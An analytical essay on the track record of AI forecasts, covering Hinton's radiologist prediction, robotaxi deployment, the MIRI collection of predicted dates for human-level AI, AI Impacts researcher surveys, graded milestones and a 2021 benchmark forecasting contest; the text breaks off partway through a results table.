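In Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists, because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

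Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. The prediction is about capability and has two deadlines. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* puts the ten-year deadline in November 2026. Hinton didn't say which scans he meant, or whether a program had to beat the average radiologist or the best one. The prescription is about the job market, since it makes sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists.

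Hinton's advice was bad, and the shortage of radiologists would be worse if medical schools had followed it. An American who started medical school in 2016 would typically have finished training as a radiologist in 2025 or 2026. By then radiologists were earning up to $571,000 a year and demand for them was growing fast, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the number of US radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years.

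The capability prediction is harder to grade. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 900 AI devices for radiology, but authorization just allows a company to sell a product for a stated purpose. In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, only 48% of the 572 respondents said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. Radiologists enthusiastic about AI were probably more likely to respond, and anyone who used one program for one kind of scan counted as a user.

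The best trial evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard screening or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Results published in 2025 showed that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading by radiologists. A follow-up in January 2026 found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, enough to show that AI-supported screening was no worse.

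That is a substantial success for learned systems, but it doesn't show that software outperforms radiologists, because a radiologist read every image in both groups. The result also covers only one disease and one type of scan.

In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The Decoder reports that he now thinks AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it undermines his advice, because if software only analyzes the images, somebody still has to do the rest of the job.

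### Why deployment took longer

Rare situations delayed the cars most. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles. It has a 99% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without one, and the audience will think the problem is nearly solved. A fleet of such cars driving four million miles a week, the distance Waymo's fleet covered in early 2026, would make 400 of those mistakes a week.

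Some rare events also affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe. So many requests arrived together that a queue formed, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A staff large enough for the usual number of requests may be far too small on such a day.

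Most radiology software looks for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist who examines a chest scan for pneumonia should also notice an unexpected tumour. A hospital that bought a very accurate pneumonia detector would still need someone to look at the whole scan.

Regulation added shorter delays. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued its first permit for a driverless pilot in June 2021 and its first for full deployment a year later, both to Cruise, which General Motors owned. On 14 August 2026, a CPUC official ruled on Waymo's plan to expand across more of the state (Huneycutt, 2026). By 2 September, Waymo was opening rides to the public in San Diego (Compton, 2026). CPUC approval seems to have been the last obstacle there, but a wait of months can't explain why promises for 2018 were still unmet in 2026.

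Liability makes companies and hospitals cautious even after they have permission to use the technology. In 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company wasn't fully open about it. Cruise's owner, General Motors, suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. In radiology, the doctor who signs a report normally takes responsibility for it. A company whose software worked without a doctor would have to accept much of that liability itself.

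Adoption also depends on whether someone will pay for the technology. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* reports that in January 2023 Brooks thought driverless taxis were "decades away from profitability". The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division has other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily on expansion, so this doesn't show that each ride loses money. But Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in California that quarter. In radiology, American insurers rarely pay extra when a radiologist uses software, so it has to save hospitals enough time to cover its price.

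Both forecasts also left out some of the work. A taxi driver can close a door that a passenger left open, but Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to go and close it. Radiologists discuss results with other doctors and use scans to guide procedures, such as blocking a blood vessel that feeds a tumour.

If a radiologist spends half her time reading scans and software doubles her reading speed, the same work takes 75% as long, so she can handle a third more patients. Even if the software read every scan instantly, she could handle only twice as many patients as before. If a hospital's caseload had grown by a third since it last hired, it would still need all its radiologists even if the doubling in reading speed worked as promised.

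## Collections of published dates for human-level AI

Brooks himself chose which executives' predictions to put on his chart, and Keenable listed only failures. A systematic search for published dates would give a fairer sample. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for such a search around 2012. Writers still cite the result as evidence that people always predict human-level AI is about twenty years away.

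### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the institute and gathered 257 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found that only 95 of them predicted when a machine with roughly human mental abilities would arrive. The others described what would follow if such a machine existed, set out a plan for building one, or raised an obstacle. The 95 therefore exclude predictions that no machine would ever think, though they could include a distant date such as 2150.

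Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. The statements below are invented examples from the year 2000:

| Statement | Year recorded | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Between 2020 and 2041" | 2030 | Midpoint of the range, rounded down |
| "A 50% chance by 2035" | 2035 | The 50% year |
| A survey of experts | The median expert's year | One entry for the whole survey |
| "Superhuman AI by 2045" | 2045 | No correction for a higher or lower level of ability |
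| "Within thirty years" | 2015 or 2030 | Armstrong decided whether it was a range or an end date |

The interpretation of a statement like "during this century" can make a large difference, since it could mean 2050 or 2100. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the collection with and without his own interpretations so that other people could make theirs. He also disclosed that one entry was his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

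AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later reread the statements. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited collection of 65 entries. The editors removed survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that didn't seem to be about general AI, and added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

For each statement, they recorded the earliest year by which the speaker had implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The midpoint rule can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, which this method avoids. But someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, even if they privately expect it by 2060. The median date in the edited collection is 2030 by Armstrong's rules and 2037 by the new one. The means are later, at 2046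 and 2067, because a few very distant dates raise them.

### The tests of 2012

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any dates. Experts tend to do well on tasks that give them quick feedback, and most people who predict human-level AI get none. People are also better at estimating how long hard work will take than at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Some forecasters in the collection expected AI as soon as computers matched the brain's processing power. That assumes no new ideas are needed, and they often gave no argument for this.

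Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. One was that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away, far enough that a wrong prediction won't embarrass the predictor during their career. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The experts also disagreed widely, and their dates were commonly 50 years apart. The researchers concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

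The other belief was the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he defined the "point" as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person making it is still alive. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within that limit. In the popular version, researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

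Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the 55 dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before that death to 30 years after it, about ten would have fallen in the same window, so the dates show little clustering around the predictors' expected deaths.

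This test fits the popular version better than Kelly's own, since a date 30 years before the predictor's death would also satisfy his wording. If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would typically predict it about 50 years ahead and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and years to AI would have a strong negative correlation. In the edited collection, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, which is further evidence against the popular version. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

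Armstrong and Sotala looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. The failures looked much like the rest on a graph of how many years ahead people had predicted AI. The researchers took this as a sign that recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

### Experts who weren't

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the published data had eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority", but none for whether the person was an expert. The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

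"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on experts. An AI researcher who explained a prediction with a model could therefore count as a non-expert, as Ben Goertzel did. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky called "made up", counted as an expert. I. J. Good, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups.

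Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, so the label "expert authority" had some connection with expertise, but it was too unreliable to support a conclusion about experts. The mistaken comparison did show that predictions with this label looked much like the others. Grace thought this unsurprising, because whether a person mentions reasons may be fairly random.

Armstrong then sorted the edited collection by the predictors' occupations. Here, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

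| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a clear preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", though it looks weaker than it did in 2012. In the original collection, 36% of all dates fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The regrouped figure is also 36%, but for a window about one and a half times as wide.

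The groups also seem to be small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 13% for "others" would be one person. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and AI researchers, in the same direction, about one time in nine.

For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date for human-level AI of 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among AI researchers and 2101 among others. AGI researchers may know something that their colleagues don't, or people who already expect quick success may be more likely to join the field. These dates can't show which explanation is right until more of them have passed.

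### Why the failures should not look like the rest

Comparing failed predictions with the whole collection has a different fault, caused by censoring. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates it with an invented history in which people always divide their predictions equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. Suppose, for example, that 30 people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and that no human-level AI exists at the end of 2010.

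By then, all 30 predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the ten-year and twenty-year ones from 1990 and the ten-year ones from 2000. That makes 30 ten-year, 20 twenty-year and 10 thirty-year failures. As in the earlier example of censoring, the failed predictions have shorter horizons on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed.

Suppose a grader in 2010 adds that year's new predictions and finds that the failed predictions and the full set have the same proportions. The table shows the fewest new predictions that could produce this match.

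| Years ahead | Made 1980 to 2000 | Failed by end of 2010 | New in 2010 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Twenty | 30 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Thirty | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 90 | 180 |

The full set already contains 30 thirty-year predictions, so it would need at least 60 twenty-year and 90 ten-year ones to match the proportions among the failed predictions. For that to happen, predictors in 2010 would have to stop making thirty-year predictions and make two ten-year predictions for every twenty-year one. A match would therefore be evidence that recent predictors differ from earlier ones, though Armstrong and Sotala treated it as evidence that they were alike.

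The bias would disappear if the groups of predictions were a century apart, because every old prediction would have come due before anyone made the new ones. In the real collection, the typical prediction is for about twenty years ahead and the gaps between predictions are also about twenty years, so the bias is large. Armstrong and Sotala also judged the resemblance by eye from only 15 failures, too few to show much about the shape of a graph. Most of the original collection still has no result, since half of its dates are 2030 or later.

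### What survives the corrections

AI Impacts compared early and late predictions directly, which avoids the problem because the comparison doesn't depend on which predictions have failed. In the edited collection, the correlation between the year a prediction was made and the predicted number of years to AI is 0.13, so the year accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that number.

Predictions from before and after 2000 also have similar distributions. The shares of the two groups that expected AI within any given number of years differ by at most about 15 percentage points, and AI Impacts calculated that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But people made most of the predictions within about two decades of one another, so the comparison reveals little about long-run trends.

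All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which is the collection's median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. This assumes the six were independent, which is doubtful for a handful of pioneers who knew one another's work. A 1972 survey of about ten times as many people found much less optimism, so the six may reflect who chose to publish a date more than what the field believed.

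People who volunteer predictions seem to differ from the rest of the field in later decades as well. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements did.

### A few social circles

Muehlhauser had commissioned the original collection for the Singularity Institute, but four years later he advised against drawing strong conclusions from it. He sorted the 65 predictions in the edited version by who had made them:

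- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, who was interested in the risks of AI, conducted in 2011 and 2012.
- 29 came from other people, according to his page.

These numbers add up to 75. The last one should almost certainly be 19, which would bring the total to 65 and make the first three groups 71% of it. That matches Muehlhauser's statement that they account for "about 70%".

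Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But they answered roughly the same questions within two years, so their 23 answers are closer to one small survey than to 23 separate observations from the history of AI. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, also belonged to the futurists' mailing lists.

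The collection may therefore consist of the predictions that were easiest for the searchers to find. Muehlhauser suspected that people with contacts in machine learning would have collected a rather different set, and in his own reading he found several predictions missing from the collection. Much of the collection also relied on secondary sources, and he often found that such sources had misreported the original.

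The collection also covers some periods thinly. It contains only three individual predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. These are too few to study how expectations changed during the boom in expert systems. The collection is also small compared with the number of published predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those in surveys.

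### Is AI always twenty years away?

Taken literally, the claim is false. Nearly two-thirds of the dates in the original collection fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years, and seven were later than 2100. A weaker version has some support, because dates one or two decades ahead were more common than others, especially among AGI researchers and futurists. Good's three central dates, all 16 to 24 years ahead, fit that pattern.

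Forecasters can keep predicting human-level AI in about 20 years without being biased. Suppose someone thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, perhaps because it depends on an idea that could come at any time. That gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If 20 years pass without it, and nothing else has changed that person's mind, they will again say "about 20 years". AI Impacts notes more generally that some reasonable probability distributions over future dates look the same after time has passed.

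Such a forecaster must eventually take the elapsed time into account. If the annual chance had been 3.4%, the probability of 60 years passing without human-level AI would be (1/2)³, or one in eight. That is a reason to suspect the early forecasters' figure was too high, but it is far from proof.

Predicted dates have also stopped staying a steady number of years away. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median Metaculus forecast for a form of AGI was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, seven years away, although it had moved two years later over the previous year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This review for RAND, most of which language models drafted and researchers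 checked, still mentions the old pattern of dates 15 to 25 years away but describes the data behind it as limited.

The shift doesn't prove that the newer dates are right, since many people may have reacted to the same impressive systems, but it does make the old cluster look more plausible. Anyone who told Kruel in 2011 or 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a year between 2027 and 2037. None of those dates has passed, and if the Metaculus median is about right, those forecasts will have been good.

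### Newer lists

No one seems to have repeated the Singularity Institute's search on the same scale, but smaller lists exist. *2025 in ai predictions*, by the LessWrong user jessicata, gathers a "convenience sample" of predictions and grades earlier ones whose dates have passed. The predictions are about AI in general, from test scores to the end of humanity.

The post grades 11 predictions about 2025, rating eight as overestimates of AI, one as an underestimate, one as correct and one as partly correct. Two of the overestimates concerned something like human-level AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

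Eight out of 11 isn't a base rate for AI predictions. According to the post, people who make striking claims about the next year or two are more likely than others to expect dramatic progress. Its compiler also prefers predictions with near dates because they are quicker to grade. For the same reasons, the many dates before 2030 in the list don't show that most experts now expect AGI that soon.

The next large group of predictions has a deadline at the end of 2026. It includes David Patterson's claim that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by then, meaning AI that can do all jobs. Unlike most predictions in the older collection, his includes a probability (100%). If no such AI exists on 31 December, its Brier score will be 1, the worst possible.

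The date attributed to a person can depend on which of their statements a collector records. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) includes a table of AGI dates from well-known figures, which lists 2029 for Musk with the note "Consistent predictions". In jessicata's list, he said in 2025 that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". A collector who records the second statement would count the forecast as wrong if such AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, while one who records the 2029 date would wait another three years.

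## Surveys of AI researchers

Unlike collections of published dates, surveys reach researchers who would never have put a date in print, and they ask everyone the same question.

### Michie's survey of 1972

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding).

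Only about a quarter of the respondents expected quick success, which doesn't fit the belief that the whole field did. The largest group, 41%, chose a date after 2022, which may yet prove right. The other 59% were too optimistic. They chose periods that ended in 1992 or 2022, and most researchers would not have called any machine human-level in either year.

AI Impacts compared Michie's survey with ten surveys since 2005. His median of 50 years was the third longest of the eleven, and most of the later medians were 20 to 40 years. However, his questionnaire apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who expected human-level machines in 30 years may have had to choose 50.

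Michie also conducted his survey after the report on machine translation and Dreyfus's criticisms had lowered expectations, so his results are weak evidence of what researchers believed in 1960. He doesn't seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 by emailing people who have recently published at leading venues. The first two surveys went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the third covered six venues.

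The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that only matched an average person at everything would not meet this standard. The question is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, and respondents are told to assume that no major disruption holds science back. A separate question is about when machines could take over every occupation.

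| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the survey's dates and details of the sample in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

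The predicted date for every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. VentureBeat gives the 2022 figure as 2060 and Portfolio as 2059. The date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT during that time is the most likely explanation. The wider choice of venues could have contributed, but the researchers, quoted by IFLScience, described the two groups of participants as similar. The fourth survey moved the date another five years earlier.

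From 2016 to 2024, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Cyc's predicted date, by contrast, slipped by about a year each year.

Low response rates make it hard to know whose views these dates represent. When Grace (2024) presented the third survey's results on a forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks were less likely to open the survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. By its own account, the fourth survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those staff expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than a complete sample would give.

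The respondents also change from one survey to the next. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016. Surveying the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, makes it possible to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

### How many answers become one date

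Each respondent gives three numbers. With what AI Impacts calls the *fixed-probabilities* wording, they name the years by which the chance of success reaches, for example, 10%, 50% and 90%. With the *fixed-years* wording, they give the chance of success within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years.

The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's numbers to show how the probability rises over time. They then average the curves, and the survey's headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

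The headline date is the year by which the researchers' average probability of high-level machine intelligence reaches 50%, so a headline date of 2042 doesn't mean that half of them expect it before 2042. Suppose three researchers put the chance of it by 2050 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, which makes the headline date 2050, even though two of the three think it probably won't exist by then.

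The 2016 results suggest that the method of summarizing answers can affect the forecast. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for the automation of all occupations was 100 years, but the combined curve gave 122 years. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, because the combined curve uses answers to both kinds of question.

In the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the average curve reaches a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027.

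### Grading the 2016 milestones

The researchers surveyed also predicted when AI would reach narrower milestones, and many of those dates have passed. Alexander graded the predictions for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. The table shows 12 of these milestones, with the median dates predicted in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved, according to Alexander |
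|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
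| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in various accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

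Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling". He counted six milestones that came early and six that came late, but his full table shows eight late ones, three of which were late by a year or less.

Censoring makes even the corrected count misleading. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026. In 2023 such a milestone could already count as early if AI had achieved it, but it couldn't yet count as late. Grouping the milestones by date avoids the problem:

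| 2016 median | Milestones | Early | On time | Late | Open in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2036 to 2066 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The researchers were too optimistic about the nearest milestones. Of the nine due by 2022, AI achieved only one on time and had still not achieved five in 2023.

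The 2026 dates look much better. If researchers place their 50% dates well, AI should achieve about half of the milestones by then, or seven or eight of the 15. It had achieved six by 2023, and synthetic speech that listeners mistake for a human recording is now common, which probably makes seven. If AI had also achieved several others by 2026, the dates were too late. The good result may be partly luck, because nearly half of all the milestones got a median of exactly ten years, and people often give round numbers when they have no detailed view.

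The most distant dates, by contrast, were too late. AI systems have since matched the best competitors on Putnam problems, about 25 years before the median forecast, and have begun to prove new research-level theorems. If those theorems are good enough for a top journal, AI reached that milestone about 40 years early.

### Disputes about what counts

Graders can disagree about nearly every milestone that ends with "as well as the best people". In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a higher rank in StarCraft than 99.8% of active players, but it didn't show it could reliably beat the very best. Alexander marked the milestone as not achieved. If AlphaStar counts, the StarCraft milestone changes from years late to a year early, and the totals become seven early and seven late.

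Alexander's tables are inconsistent on two other milestones. His table for 2016 marks speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved, but his table for 2022 marks both as not achieved. Without them, the number of early milestones falls from six to four. Two graders could be expected to agree on transcription only if the resolution criterion specified the accents, the recording quality and the human transcribers.

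Whether the laundry milestone has been met depends on its wording. Robots now fold clothes in demonstrations, so "can fold a shirt" would count as achieved, but "as well as the best people" probably would not. Angry Birds may have a different problem, because few laboratories have much reason to work on it. A milestone can be missed because nobody tried very hard. Forecasters have to predict that lack of effort, but it is not evidence that the task is difficult.

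By October 2026 the dates of 28 of the 32 milestones had arrived, including 12 that were still open when Alexander graded them in 2023. Until those 12 are graded again, the number of late milestones could be anywhere from 8 to 20.

### The same milestones in 2022

The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions, and the new medians were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected. None could yet have been late, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median was 2024. But eight of the nine came before the researchers' 90% confidence intervals began, which is strong evidence of overconfidence.

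AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, and all three judges Alexander cites accepted that it met the milestone, but the median forecast in the 2022 survey was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the survey would include only things AI couldn't yet do.

That explanation doesn't work for the five milestones that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the milestones, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

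Alexander suggests that people give a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current year is. The median dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone had kept to their original dates. The typical milestone moved by three years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky that AI improved at about the rate their guesses implied.

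Respondents to the third survey corrected some of the pessimism, giving earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 milestones. They also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. Coding agents can very probably do both already. But the forecast for theorem proving moved in the wrong direction, from 2037 in the previous survey to about 2045, based on the 22-year estimate reported by VentureBeat.

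### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In 2016, researchers' forecasts depended on whether the question fixed the year or the probability. One group, asked when image classification would have a 50% chance of being achieved, answered 2020. Another group, asked for the probability by 2026, answered 50%. If the chance was already 50% by 2020, it should have been well above 50% by 2026.

The fixed-years wording generally leads to later dates, possibly because respondents with no firm opinion pick a middling probability for whatever year the question mentions. AI Impacts uses both wordings and combines the results, so neither wording alone determines the headline date. The average still depends partly on how many people saw each version.

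### Tasks and occupations

A much larger discrepancy appears between the answers about tasks and occupations. In 2016, the date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks, and in the fourth survey it was still 56 years later. But a job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation.

AI Impacts asks each question to a different group of people, so this can happen without any respondent being inconsistent. But it assigns the questions at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups can't explain a gap of decades.

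The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what researchers imagine happening between these dates. In the third survey, the two dates are 69 years apart, and throughout that time machines would be better than people at every task, including AI research. The gap is even stranger given that the median respondent in 2016 put an 80% chance on dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

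Some respondents may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about deployment. It was about when machines "could be built" to do the work, but a job, unlike a task, brings to mind customers, unions and laws. The order of the questions may also matter, because respondents consider a list of particular occupations before the question about all occupations, and a difficult example may make automating all of them seem further away.

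The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. According to Portfolio, they think differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that in 2023, four differently worded questions about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad gave similar results, with a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the other. Wording therefore doesn't distort every answer equally, but this doesn't make the predicted dates more reliable, because they clearly differ between questions.

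In the fourth survey, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the date from 2042 to 2098, so either year could be quoted as the researchers' forecast. That 56-year difference is more than ten times the change since the previous survey. Comparisons over time with the same wording are more reliable. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, by 18 years for tasks and 66 for occupations, which is good evidence that researchers now expect faster progress, but not that either date is right.

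A newer poll used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. The sample is small and the definition leaves out physical work, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved since December 2024.

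In the same poll, 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% held both views. Most of these respondents were presumably predicting when someone would have a new idea, which Armstrong and Sotala considered one of the hardest things to forecast.

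## Scored forecasts: tournaments, panels and scenarios

The disputes over StarCraft and laundry arose because the survey's milestones had no numerical test. Since 2019, several groups have asked instead for forecasts of numbers that somebody would publish anyway, such as the best score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems.

### A contest on mathematics and exam questions

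In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school to professional level. The other two tested whether programs could recognize actions in videos and classify images altered to cause errors.

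| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

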